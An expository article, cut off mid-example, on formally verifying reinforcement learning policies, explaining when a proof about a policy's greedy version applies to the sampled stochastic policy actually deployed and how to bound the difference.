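# Verifying the greedy version of a stochastic policy: what the result says about the policy that is deployed

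## Stochastic policies, greedy policies and what a verifier computes

Reinforcement learning trains software to make sequences of decisions. The software acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Training produces a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, which most current systems represent with a neural network. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) name autonomous driving and energy systems among the fields where developers want to use such policies, and point out that testing alone cannot rule out rare failures there. This is why there is interest in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a trained policy meets a stated requirement.

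Many learned policies choose actions partly at random. Verification studies often check a simplified version that always takes the most probable action, and report the result as one about the trained policy. Whether that report is accurate depends on a few definitions.

### The environment, the policy and its greedy version

The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, define it by a finite set of states with one initial state, a finite set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and each action available in it. Labels such as "goal" or "collision" mark the states that a requirement refers to. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier states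 or actions.

A delivery robot at a warehouse crossing has three actions. Going ahead takes it to its goal. Waiting leaves it at the crossing, where it must decide again. Turning left sends it through a forklift lane, where it collides half the time and otherwise reaches the goal by a longer route. The run ends when the robot reaches the goal or collides. The one-in-two chance of a collision in the forklift lane is part of the environment, so no policy can change it.

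A stochastic policy assigns a probability to each action available in a state, and the robot draws its action from that distribution. Suppose the policy at the crossing gives 0.7 to going ahead, 0.2 to waiting and 0.1 to turning left. The policy is memoryless, so a robot that has just waited draws again with the same three probabilities.

These probabilities usually come from a function called softmax. The network outputs one score per action, and softmax raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

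probability of action i = exp(score i) / (sum of exp(score j) over all actions j)

Scores of about 1.95, 0.69 and 0 have exponentials of about 7, 2 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Exponentials are always positive, so softmax never gives an action a probability of exactly zero. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) uses the standard term "support" for the set of outcomes with a probability above zero. At the crossing, the support contains all three actions, including the left turn.

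The greedy policy, also called the argmax version, is the deterministic policy that always takes the stochastic policy's most probable action. At the crossing, it always goes ahead. Because the exponential function is increasing, the most probable action is also the one with the highest raw score, so one can find the greedy action without computing softmax. The non-greedy probability is the chance that the stochastic policy takes any other action, here 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Two thirds of these departures at the crossing are harmless waits, so the non-greedy probability is a poor measure of harm.

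### Why training produces random policies

REINFORCE and proximal policy optimization (PPO), two widely used training algorithms, try actions and then adjust the network's weights to make the actions that turned out well more probable. Randomness helps because a robot that always went ahead would never learn what happens when it waits or turns left. According to OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, PPO explores by sampling actions from the latest version of its stochastic policy.

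Probabilities also give the training algorithm a slope to follow. A tiny change in the weights shifts a probability of 0.7 slightly, but it almost never changes which action ranks highest, so the greedy choice provides no slope. PPO's objective uses the ratio between an action's new and old probability. If going ahead did better than expected, the objective rises with that ratio up to a limit, typically between 1.1 and 1.3. With a limit of 1.2, the algorithm gains from raising 0.7 as far as 0.84 in one update and gains nothing beyond that. If the robot drew the left turn and did worse than expected, the algorithm gains from lowering 0.1 as far as 0.08.

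The policy typically becomes less random during training, as OpenAI notes. But softmax keeps every probability above zero, and PPO's update has no target for how small the non-greedy probability must be when training stops. Some designers also want the policy to be random. Bacci and Parker mention adversarial environments, trade-offs between objectives and symmetry breaking as reasons. For example, two identical robots that meet in a corridor and always dodge towards the same wall will block each other forever, but they will soon get past if they dodge at random.

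### From a policy to a probability

An MDP alone does not determine the probability of a collision, because that probability depends on how actions are chosen. Fixing a policy gives the induced Markov chain, in which every state has exactly one distribution over next states. Under the greedy policy, the warehouse chain goes from the crossing to the goal with probability 1. Under the stochastic policy, the chain combines the policy's action probabilities with the environment's transition probabilities. The robot turns left with probability 0.1, and half of left turns end in a collision, so the chain moves from the crossing to collision with probability 0.05. It stays at the crossing with probability 0.2 and reaches the goal with probability 0.75.

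A probabilistic model checker is a program that takes such a model and a formal property and computes the probability that the property holds. Storm and PRISM are two of the best-known. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, describe how the program builds the full table of states and transitions from a compact description, simplifies it, and solves a system of equations. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, contrasts this with simulation, which estimates the probability from a sample of runs, whereas Storm computes it on the whole chain, up to a small numerical error.

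The simplest such quantity is a reachability probability, the chance of ever entering a given set of states. The symbol ◇ stands for "eventually", so P(◇ collision) is the probability that the robot collides at some point. P(◇≤k collision) is the probability that it collides within k steps, where k is the horizon, the number of decisions the property covers. PRISM's language uses F for ◇ and F<=k for ◇≤k.

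For a fixed horizon, the calculation works backwards, using a rule that Bacci and Parker state in three cases. If the state carries the label, the probability is 1. If it does not and no steps remain, the probability is 0. Otherwise it is the sum, over next states, of the probability of moving there times the probability of reaching the label from there with one fewer step left. At the crossing, the probability is 0.05 within one step and 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.06 within two, since a robot that waited faces the same risk again. Without a bound on the number of steps, the probability x satisfies x = 0.05 + 0.2x, so x = 0.0625. Larger models need one such equation per state, and the model checker solves them together.

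| Probability of a collision | Within 1 step | Within 2 steps | Within 3 steps | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stochastic policy | 5% | 6% | 6.2% | 6.25% |

Each row is for one policy. A model checker can also leave the policy unspecified and compute the minimum and maximum probabilities over all policies, which PRISM writes as Pmin and Pmax. For the robot, Pmin is 0 and Pmax is 0.5, and a policy that always turns left attains the maximum. Every policy's probability lies within these bounds, but they don't show where a particular policy falls.

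Volk and colleagues show how much the policy matters with a small example, a cooperative children's game in which players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The policy with the best chance of winning wins with probability 0.63. They fixed that policy, built its Markov chain and computed a probability of 0.77 that the players pick all the cherries before the raven arrives. A different policy, which aims at cherries, raises that probability to 0.91 under the same rules.

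### Impossible, or at most 5%

A safety requirement can require that a collision be impossible, meaning that no sequence of transitions in the model leads from the start to a collision, or that the probability of a collision be at most 5%. A model checker can return yes or no for either kind. PRISM's *The P operator* explains that a property with a bound, such as P<=0.05 [ F "collision" ], yields true or false, while P=? [ F "collision" ] yields the probability itself. The probability is more informative because it determines the answer for every threshold. In an example from Gross, a policy that reaches its goal with probability 0.82 satisfies a requirement of at least 0.8 and violates one of at least 0.9.

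The impossibility claim depends only on which transitions exist. At the crossing, it holds for the greedy policy but fails for the stochastic one, and it would still fail if the left turn had a probability of one in a million. The 5% claim also depends on the transition probabilities and the horizon. The stochastic policy just meets the limit for one decision but exceeds it for two. If further training had changed the policy's probabilities to 0.79, 0.2 and 0.01, the eventual collision probability would fall to 0.625%, well within the limit, but a collision would still be possible.

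### Why verifiers take the greedy action

One reason to fix a single action in each state is to keep the model small. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that connects learned policies to the model checker Storm. The tool starts in the initial state, queries the policy for one action, adds only the states that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. In a test on a 10 × 10 grid with two moving obstacles, the full MDP had about 1.08 million states and 118.6 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on a laptop with 8 GB. The chain for one trained policy had a million states but only 29.3 million transitions, and Storm could check it. Building the chain took 3,106 seconds and checking it took 226.

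With a stochastic policy, the builder must follow every action in the support, which under softmax is normally every available action. Gross and Spieker measured the difference on policies trained with PPO. In a grid world where an agent avoids two obstacles, the greedy version produced a model with 625 states and 8,698 transitions in 1.5 seconds. The stochastic policy produced one with 15,625 states and 892,165 transitions in 1,325 seconds. In all four of their comparisons, the stochastic policy's chain had exactly as many states as the model built with no policy, so it lost the saving in states that makes policy verification attractive.

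Other tools analyse the network itself, usually one decision at a time and without a model of the environment. The user supplies a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and the tool either proves that the condition holds throughout the range or returns a counterexample. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot that faces an obstacle and can go forward, left or right. The condition is that the larger of the left and right scores exceeds the forward score. Proving this shows that the greedy policy does not go forward, but because the condition only compares ranks, it puts no useful limit on how often a policy that samples will do so. For example, at the warehouse crossing the left turn ranks last of the three actions, but the robot still takes it on one draw in ten.

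The restriction to ranks has a technical cause. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, explain that network verifiers work best when the user fixes the chosen action in advance, because the property then reduces to a few linear inequalities. For example, "the robot goes ahead" becomes "the score for ahead is at least as high as the scores for waiting and left". Many of these tools rely on the network being piecewise linear, meaning that its inputs can be divided into regions within which the output is a linear function of the input. Softmax is not piecewise linear because it uses exponentials, so Bacci and Parker had to extend existing methods based on mixed-integer linear programming, an optimisation technique, to handle it.

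Conventional model checkers face a more basic obstacle because, as Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe, they determine whether a property holds on a finite automaton of states and transitions. Such an automaton can record that the robot may go ahead, wait or turn left, but not the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the user enters all three transitions, the checker reports that a collision is possible, and it would report the same for every softmax policy at this crossing, good or bad. If the user enters only the greedy action, the result depends on the policy again.

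The shortcut therefore has sound engineering motives, and nothing is lost if the robot in use also acts greedily. Zangooei and colleagues observe that developers of networking applications commonly sample actions during training and switch to the most probable action afterwards. The switch can be a single setting. In Stable-Baselines3, a library of training algorithms, the "deterministic" argument in the prediction call selects greedy or sampled behaviour, and the weights are the same either way. One network therefore gives two policies. Under the greedy policy the robot always goes ahead at the crossing, while under the sampled policy it eventually collides in one run out of sixteen. The proof covers the greedy policy, so we need to know which of the two is the deployed policy, the rule that picks the actions in use.

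## Finding out which policy was verified and which one acts

Every verification result involves two action rules. The verifier uses one to build the model or to write the condition on the network's outputs, and the deployed system uses the other to choose actions. Each rule can be greedy or stochastic, and the result describes the deployed policy only when both are greedy or both are stochastic.

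| | Greedy policy deployed | Sampled policy deployed |
|---|---|---|
| **Greedy policy verified** | Match | Mismatch: the proof leaves out every non-greedy action |
| **Stochastic policy verified** | Mismatch: the probability belongs to a policy that nobody runs | Match |

Verifying the greedy policy is enough if it is also the deployed policy, as it is on many robots. For continuous actions such as steering angles, the network typically outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve. The policy samples from this curve during training, but developers often have the finished robot execute the mean. Because the mean is the curve's most probable value, this is the greedy policy, and a proof about it applies to the robot.

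Trouble starts when someone verifies the greedy policy and deploys the sampled one, as with the warehouse robot that samples at the crossing.

The reverse mismatch, in which the stochastic policy is verified and the greedy one is deployed, is rarer. It can also cause failures, because the greedy policy drops the actions that the stochastic policy takes less often, and some of those may be needed to reach the goal. Suppose the trained robot at the crossing waited with probability 0.5, went ahead with probability 0.4 and turned left with probability 0.1. The stochastic policy would then reach the goal in 90% of runs, while the greedy policy would wait forever.

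### Reading a study for the rule it used

COOL-MC takes a single action from the trained policy in each state, so it does not check a stochastic policy together with its probabilities. A reader could conclude otherwise from the 2022 paper that presented the tool. Gross and colleagues wrote there that they take the trained policy "exactly as is", and they listed REINFORCE, which produces a stochastic policy, among the supported training algorithms. But the phrase comes from a comparison with Bacci and Parker, whose method encodes the network as a mixed-integer program and therefore works only for certain architectures. It means that COOL-MC leaves the network unchanged, and does not describe how the network's output becomes an action.

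Two years later, Gross and Spieker stated explicitly that COOL-MC supports stochastic policies by always choosing the action with the highest probability, which they call a deterministic safety estimation. Dennis Gross is the first author of both papers, so this amounts to a clarification from the developers. Someone who had read only the 2022 paper would have had to infer how the tool handles stochastic policies.

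The user instructions leave the same gap. In the instructions for *MC PIA*, a related branch of the software, the example command for checking a trained policy specifies the training run, the environment file and the property, but not the action rule. The rule therefore depends on how the agent's code chooses the action it returns to the model builder. This matters because the instructions have users retrain or deploy the policy depending on the result of the check.

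A less obvious error occurs when a builder requests one action per state and the agent's code samples that action. The builder then records one random draw in each state and treats it as fixed. The verified policy is an arbitrary deterministic policy that will not be run again, and it differs from both the greedy policy and the stochastic one. Building the model twice with different random seeds and comparing the two chains will usually expose the error.

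### A worked example: three bridges

Gross's 2026 study of bridge maintenance shows how to work out which policy was verified and which one acts. Each year, a policy chooses no action, minor maintenance, major maintenance or replacement for each of three bridges, which share a budget that refills every four years. Each bridge's condition is rated from 9 (excellent) down to 0 (failed). Gross trained the policy with PPO and used COOL-MC to compute a 3.55% probability that at least one bridge fails within the 20-year planning horizon. He describes such results as exact guarantees, but warns that the deterioration rates are artificial, so the figure is not a forecast for real bridges.

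PPO trains a stochastic policy. With a full budget, a softmax policy gives some probability to each of the 63 affordable combinations of actions for the three bridges. To tell which policy the 3.55% figure describes, a reader needs to know how the calculation treated those probabilities.

The formal definitions are the quickest place to look. Gross defines a policy as a function from an observation to a single action, so it is deterministic. The model-building algorithm is consistent with this definition, since it uses one action per state and never multiplies a transition probability by an action probability.

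The size of the model provides an independent check, even for papers with vaguer definitions. The complete MDP has 156,579 states and about 50.9 million transitions, or roughly 325 transitions per state. The chain behind the 3.55% has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, or about eight per state. A single combination of actions would produce about eight transitions if each of the three bridges has about two possible outcomes, such as keeping its condition or losing one level. A chain that followed every affordable combination would be far larger.

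So the 3.55% describes a deterministic version of the PPO policy. The paper does not state how that version picks its one action, but given Gross and Spieker's account of COOL-MC, it presumably takes the most probable one.

The paper also doesn't specify how a deployed policy would choose actions. Gross writes about infrastructure managers who need to understand why the policy recommends an action. A manager would presumably want the top-ranked plan rather than a random draw, and in that case the 3.55% figure applies, within the limits of the artificial data. If an engineer connected the same network to software that samples, the failure probability could be higher or lower, and we couldn't tell which from the study. A careful summary would be that the greedy version of the PPO policy has a failure probability of 3.55% in this model.

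Some of the study's other findings depend even more on the action rule. Gross labelled every state in the chain with its chosen action and found no state in which the policy leaves all three bridges alone. He concludes that the policy always performs at least some maintenance. This is true of the greedy version but would be false if actions were sampled, because softmax gives doing nothing a positive probability in every state.

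The simulator also replaces any selected combination that exceeds the remaining budget with the first available one in lexicographic order, which is to do nothing on all three bridges. A sampling policy would therefore sometimes do nothing because it drew a combination that exceeded the budget. Such fallbacks are part of the action rule, so anyone comparing the verified policy with the deployed one has to check that both use the same fallback.

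In Gross's platelet study, also from 2026, a PPO policy decides how many units of platelets a blood bank should order. Gross again defines a policy as deterministic. He reports a 2.9% probability that the bank runs out of stock within 200 steps. He also reports that the policy never selects several of the possible order quantities. If the probabilities come from softmax, this can again be true only of the greedy version.

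### Stochastic policies "treated as deterministic"

Researchers who analyse the network directly make the same substitution, and may explain it in an appendix. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, studied a small wheeled robot that must reach a target without a map. Seven laser sensors measure the distance to obstacles, and the network scores three actions: step forward, turn left and turn right. The team selected 780 trained networks, 260 from each of three algorithms, all with a success rate of at least 96% during training. Two of the algorithms, REINFORCE and PPO, produce stochastic policies. The third, DDQN, estimates each action's value and produces no probabilities, so it normally takes the action with the highest score.

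In the main text, the authors call all of these policies deterministic. In an appendix, they explain that they trained the stochastic ones as usual and "then treated them as deterministic".

They checked six properties of each network with a verifier called Marabou. For the three that concern collisions, Marabou searched for sensor readings at which an obstacle is close, the robot has room to turn, and the network still ranks going forward above its other actions. It found such readings for 752 of the 780 networks. The other three properties concern loops in which the robot turns on the spot forever. Only two networks, both trained with PPO, passed all six checks.

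The proof of a loop needs a deterministic policy. If the robot turns right and then left, it is back at its original sensor readings, and a deterministic policy must then repeat the same two turns forever, so Marabou could establish an infinite loop by examining only two decisions. Of the 260 PPO networks, 214 failed this check. A robot that sampled its actions from the same networks would eventually leave the loop, because a forward step has a positive probability at every decision. If that probability were 1%, the robot would still be turning in place after 100 decisions in about 37% of cases, and after 500 in fewer than 1%.

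According to the appendix, the team counted a collision only if the forward score beat the next-highest score by a set margin, so that the algorithms could be compared fairly. For PPO networks this margin was 4.821. If softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as is usual for PPO with a fixed list of actions, a lead of 4.821 makes the forward step about 124 times as probable as the runner-up (e^4.821 ≈ 124). With two turns as the alternatives, the robot then goes forward with a probability of at least 124/126, or about 98%. In the collisions that Marabou found for PPO networks, a robot that samples its actions would therefore almost always collide too.

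A pass shows only that the forward score never leads by more than the margin, so the stochastic policy could still move forward with a probability of up to 124/125, or about 99%. It does not prove that the greedy robot turns away from the obstacle either, because the forward score can still be the highest by a smaller amount. Anyone reusing such a result should look up the action rule and the exact condition that the verifier checked.

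Amir and colleagues note that, for stochastic policies, their approach can detect only that a property may be violated, not how likely the violation is. This caveat is accurate for the violations that Marabou found, but it does not cover the case in which Marabou finds no violation for the greedy version and the sampling robot still commits one. The authors name the probabilistic verification of stochastic policies as future work.

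The team reproduced some of the failures on a physical robot. Their explanation of the loops relies on the "deterministic nature of the controller", so the robot presumably ran the same greedy policy that was verified. The 96% success rate, however, comes from training, when REINFORCE and PPO sample their actions, so for these two algorithms the success rates and the verification results probably describe different policies with the same weights.

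Raviv and colleagues (2023) use the greedy version to find counterexamples and a probabilistic model checker to measure how often the softmax version succeeds. This is sensible because a finite run that ends in a violation under the greedy policy is also possible under the softmax policy, so the counterexample remains valid. Measuring a success rate requires the action probabilities, which the greedy version no longer has.

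### What the word "probabilistic" refers to

A study can compute probabilities and still leave out the policy's randomness. In one example from the 2022 COOL-MC paper, an agent has to cross a frozen lake without falling into the water. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips in another. Gross and colleagues computed a probability of 0.18 that their trained agent falls in. Their model contains only one action per state, so all the randomness in this figure comes from the ice. An agent that sampled its actions would add a second source of randomness, and the probability would generally be different.

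The same distinction separates two works by Bacci and Parker with similar titles. The word "probabilistic" describes the guarantees in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) and the policies in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The first paper's tool, MOSAIC, handles non-probabilistic policies, and the probabilities come from the environment. The second paper's method takes the policies' action probabilities into account. Gross and Spieker's introduction cites both as research on verifying stochastic policies, so reading a related-work section is not a reliable way to learn which policy a tool checks.

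In a third sense, "probabilistic" describes the verification method. Marzari and colleagues divide verification methods into formal and probabilistic ones. A formal method in their sense aims to cover every input in a given region, such as all sensor readings within a certain error of the true value. A probabilistic method estimates or bounds how likely the policy is to select an unsafe action when the input varies within that region. The probability then comes from the input or from the method's confidence, so the policy itself can be entirely deterministic.

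The overview table in this 2026 survey does not show how common each practice is. It sorts tools by method, horizon, network architecture, type of property and strength of guarantee, but has no column for greedy or sampled actions. Only three of the entries deal with more than one decision at a time. Most of the others analyse a single evaluation of the network, whose outputs may be action values, probabilities or control commands. For those tools, the action rule appears only in the condition the user writes on the outputs. The same tool can be used in one study that verifies the policy it deploys and in another that does not, so a reader cannot tell from the tool's name whether the two policies match.

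### How software sets the rule in use

Software often samples actions by default. In *Explorative action or not?*, a thread on the forum for Ray, the project that includes the RLlib library, hridayns asked how to tell whether an action was exploratory or came from the policy's outputs. Someone replied that PPO's actions in RLlib are always exploratory because it samples from the distribution by default. This default can remain in place after training. In another thread, *Action Masking Model*, a user loaded a trained policy, ran the same evaluation several times and got different rewards. The code passed in the observation and requested an action without specifying how to choose it. The user wanted to switch to the most probable of the permitted actions.

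Someone has to make this switch, and its name varies by library. It is the "deterministic" argument in Stable-Baselines3 and the "act_deterministically" option in ChainerRL's REINFORCE agent. To learn which rule is deployed, a verifier should look for the setting in the code that runs the system, not in the training script, because the two can differ.

Some libraries offer more than two choices. In duo-ai, the call that requests an action from a PPO policy takes a temperature, a number that controls how random the choice is. The default is 1.0, and a temperature of 0 selects the greedy action. In the usual definition, the software divides every score by the temperature before it applies softmax, so values between 0 and 1 make the most probable action more probable still. (Language models have the same setting.)

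If the warehouse robot samples its actions at a temperature of 0.5, the scores at the crossing double. Their exponentials change from about 7, 2 and 1 to 49, 4 and 1, and the action probabilities change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The probability of an eventual collision falls from 6.25% to 1%, so neither the greedy result of zero nor the original stochastic result applies to this robot. A verifier who includes the action probabilities must therefore use the same temperature as the deployed system.

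If the code is unclear, one can test the policy by giving it the same observation repeatedly. At the crossing, a policy that samples with the original probabilities would go ahead 20 times in a row in fewer than one in a thousand tests, so 20 identical actions are good evidence of a greedy rule. The test is weak in states where one action has nearly all the probability. If the top action has probability 0.99, a sampling policy produces 20 identical actions 82% of the time. The test works best with observations for which the two highest scores are close together.

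For a running system, one can compare the logged actions with the network's top-ranked action for each logged observation. The log should record the action the environment received, because a filter, a fallback or a shield may change an action after the policy has chosen it. The Ray user, for example, found that the action that reached the environment differed from the one the library returned as the agent's last action. If the logged actions differ from the top-ranked ones, the system is not following the plain greedy policy. The cause may be sampling or a later component that overrides the policy, and in either case a proof about the greedy policy alone does not cover what the system does.

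## Calculating how much of a greedy result carries over

A proof about the greedy policy also gives some information about the sampled policy. The two behave identically until the sampled policy takes its first non-greedy action, so the probability of such an action limits how much their failure probabilities can differ. Someone who has built the greedy chain can compute this limit by storing one extra number per state.

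### The transfer bound

Let p(s) be the probability that the stochastic policy takes the greedy action in state s, so it takes a different action with probability 1 − p(s). The requirement covers T decisions, and a run ends early if it reaches the goal or a failure such as a collision.

Consider one run in which every action is greedy. Under the greedy policy, its probability is the product of the environment's transition probabilities along the way. The sampled policy can produce the same run, but it must also draw the greedy action at every decision. Its probability for this run is therefore the same product multiplied by p(s) for each state in which it decides. Adding up all such runs gives c, the probability that the sampled policy takes only greedy actions:

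c = average over greedy runs of p(s₀) × p(s₁) × … × p(s at the last decision)

The sampled policy can fail in a run with only greedy actions or in a run with a deviation. Each all-greedy run is at most as probable under sampling as under the greedy policy, so these runs add at most the greedy policy's failure probability. All runs with a deviation together have probability 1 − c, even if every one of them fails. This gives

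P(sampled policy fails) ≤ P(greedy policy fails) + (1 − c)

Likewise, the greedy policy's failure probability exceeds the sampled policy's by at most 1 − c. Sampling makes each greedy run less probable, and these reductions add up to 1 − c over all greedy runs, so they cannot add up to more than that over the failing ones. At the warehouse crossing, the greedy robot reaches its goal after one decision, so c is 0.7 and the gap can be at most 30 percentage points. The actual gap is 6.25 points.

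Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove a more general version for policies that imitate an expert. They let one policy control the run and draw an action from the other in each state visited. The policies' expected total rewards differ by at most the probability that the two actions differ at least once, times the range of possible total rewards. For a greedy and a sampled policy, that probability is 1 − c. If a failure counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the range is 1, so the bound is also 1 − c.

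Foster and colleagues also show that it makes no difference which policy controls the run. A tester can therefore estimate c by multiplying the p(s) values within each greedy run and averaging the products across runs, or by measuring the share of sampled runs that contain no deviation.

No better bound is possible from c alone, because the gap is exactly 1 − c when the greedy policy never fails and every deviation from it leads to a failure.

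### How small the non-greedy probability must be

If the probability of a non-greedy action is at most ε in every state the greedy policy reaches, then c is at least (1 − ε)^T and the gap is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^T.

| Non-greedy probability at most | 10 decisions | 100 decisions | 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
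| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The same expression appears in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which presents a training algorithm that limits how much a policy changes in each update. In the proof, the old and new policies run with the same random seed. If they disagree with probability at most α in every state, the probability that they have disagreed before step t is at most 1 − (1 − α)^t. The transfer bound needs a limit on the probability of deviating only in states the greedy policy reaches, because it counts any run that deviates as a possible failure from that point.

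To keep the gap to 1% over 100 decisions, ε must be about 0.0001, which is hard for a softmax policy to achieve. With four actions, and the other three scores equal, the top score would have to exceed them by about 10.3. A lead of 3 leaves a non-greedy probability of 13%, even though it may look decisive in the raw scores.

Using the largest non-greedy probability can also make the result needlessly weak. Suppose a greedy run has 99 decisions with a non-greedy probability of 0.0001 and one with 0.3. Applying 0.3 to all 100 decisions gives a bound of almost 100%. Multiplying the separate greedy probabilities gives c = 0.7 × 0.9999^99 ≈ 0.693, and a bound of 30.7%. Computing c from the separate values of p(s) is therefore worthwhile when they are available.

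### Adding a sink to the greedy chain

A model checker can do this calculation on a slightly modified greedy chain:

1. While building the chain, store p(s) together with the greedy action for each state. The builder already evaluates the network there, so this requires no additional evaluations.
2. Multiply the probability of every transition out of s by p(s).
3. Add a state labelled "deviated" that no run can leave, known as a sink, and add a transition to it from each s with probability 1 − p(s). Leave the failure and goal states as they are.
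4. Compute the probability of reaching either a failure or the sink within T steps. In PRISM's language, the property is P=? [ F<=T ("failure" | "deviated") ], with a number in place of T.

The result is an upper bound on the sampled policy's risk, because every failing run either takes only greedy actions until it fails or deviates first. The probability of reaching a failure without entering the sink is a lower bound. The values of p(s) must be those at the deployed temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, the upper bound at the crossing falls from 30% to about 9%.

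The construction gives slightly more precise bounds than adding 1 − c to the greedy result. If the greedy policy fails with probability q, and the probability of a non-greedy action is at most ε at each of T decisions, the sampled policy's risk lies between (1 − ε)^T × q and 1 − (1 − ε)^T × (1 − q). In Gross's bridge study, q was 3.55% over 20 yearly decisions. If the probability of a non-greedy action were at most 1% a year, a sampled version of that policy would fail with a probability between 2.9% and 21.1%. Proving that its risk stays below 5% would require a non-greedy probability of at most about 0.08% a year.

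Model checkers for very large systems already use such a sink. *STAMINA* (Neupane, Myers and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool for models with infinitely many states. The tool stops exploring a path when the path's estimated probability falls below a threshold, and sends the remaining probability to an absorbing state. The lower bound is the probability of the property without that state, and the upper bound adds the probability in the state. *Approximation Techniques for Stochastic Analysis of Biological Systems* (2019) states that the distance between the bounds equals the probability collected in the absorbing state.

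Such an interval can be uninformative at first. Neupane and colleagues bounded the probability that a genetic switch turns on within one cell cycle. With a coarse threshold, the interval ran from 0 to 0.9997. Using finer thresholds, and therefore more states, narrowed it to between 0.99174 and 0.99180. If a required limit lies inside the interval, the check is inconclusive and the user has to explore more of the model.

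The greedy chain can be refined similarly by keeping deviations that lead back to states already in the chain, instead of sending them to the sink. At the crossing, waiting is such a deviation. If only the left turn leads to the sink, the upper bound x satisfies x = 0.1 + 0.2x, so it falls from 30% to 12.5%. Following the left turn through the forklift lane as well gives the exact value, 6.25%. In a large model, each extension of this kind adds states, so the user can stop once the bound is low enough to meet the requirement.

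### Why counterexamples carry over better than proofs

With n available actions, the sampled policy picks the most probable one, which is the greedy action, with probability at least 1/n. Its chance of picking the greedy action k times in a row is therefore at least (1/n)^k. If the greedy policy fails within k decisions with probability q, the sampled policy can follow the same failing runs, so it fails within k decisions with probability at least q × (1/n)^k.

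This minimum is only 1 in 1,024 when there are four actions and the greedy policy is certain to fail after five decisions. But if the policy gives each greedy action on that run a probability of 0.9, the sampled policy follows the run 59% of the time. Multiplying the action probabilities along a counterexample gives a minimum failure frequency from that starting state, which Amir and colleagues' approach does not provide. The calculation does not help with their infinite loops, because a robot that samples its actions eventually leaves them.

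A proof that the greedy policy never fails does not give a similarly useful guarantee about the sampled policy. Because the greedy action's probability p(s) is at least 1/n, the sampled policy's risk is at most 1 − (1/n)^T, which is already 99.9% for four actions and five decisions. A real policy can come close to this extreme. Gross and Spieker trained one whose collision probability was 0 under greedy actions and 1 under sampling. The proof is informative about the sampled policy only with evidence that deviations from the greedy action are rare or harmless.

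### The exact difference

The transfer bound treats every deviation as a possible failure. The performance difference lemma gives the exact difference by accounting for what each deviation does. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) counts the lemma among the most basic tools for analysing reinforcement learning algorithms, and *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) names a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford as one of the first to state it.

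Let F(s) be the probability that the greedy policy fails when it starts in s. Let F(s, a) be the probability of failure if the robot takes action a in s and acts greedily from then on. For a fixed horizon, the number of remaining decisions counts as part of the state. The lemma then gives

P(sampled fails) − P(greedy fails) = sum over states s of V(s) × D(s)

Here V(s) is the expected number of decisions that the sampled policy makes in s. D(s) is the probability-weighted average of F(s, a) over the actions the policy may draw, minus F(s). It measures how much a single draw in s changes the risk if the robot acts greedily afterwards.

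The proof in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* uses a telescoping sum, which here applies to the values of F at each state along a sampled run. The first value is the greedy policy's failure probability from the start, and the last is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it did not. The changes in F therefore add up to the outcome minus the greedy failure probability. Averaged over all sampled runs, this total is the difference between the two policies' failure probabilities, and D(s) is the average change in F at one decision in s.

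At the warehouse crossing, the sampled robot decides 1.25 times on average, because it waits one time in five and then decides again. F is 0 at the crossing and after a wait, and 0.5 after a left turn. The robot turns left with probability 0.1, so D is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Multiplying this by 1.25 gives the correct 6.25%.

Computing the difference this way needs information that the greedy chain may not contain, because V(s) counts the sampled policy's visits, which can include states that the greedy policy never enters from the start. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (2023) writes the lemma in a form that allows averaging over the greedy policy's states instead, but this form requires the sampled policy's own risk after each action. At the crossing, that risk is 0.0625 after a wait and 0.5 after a left turn, so the sum is 0.2 × 0.0625 + 0.1 ×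 0.5 = 0.0625. The result is the same, but the calculation requires already knowing the risk after a wait, which is the number being sought.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* avoids this circularity by approximating the new policy's visits with the old policy's, and shows that the resulting error shrinks with the square of the disagreement probability. For a greedy and a sampled policy, this means using the greedy policy's visits for V(s). The greedy robot decides once at the crossing, so the approximation gives 5% instead of 6.25%. It can be too high or too low, so it is a useful estimate but cannot replace the upper bound from the sink.

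### A worked example: the cliff-walking grid

The cliff-walking grid, a standard textbook example in reinforcement learning, has four rows and twelve columns. The robot starts in the bottom-left corner, its goal is the bottom-right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. It can move up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. In the textbook version, the robot loses 1 point for each move and 100 points for a fall, which also returns it to the start. In the calculations below, the first fall counts as a failure and ends the run.

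The shortest safe route goes up one cell, right along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal. The following greedy policy takes it:

| Row | Column 1 | Columns 2 to 11 | Column 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (top) | right | right | down |
| 3 | right | right | down |
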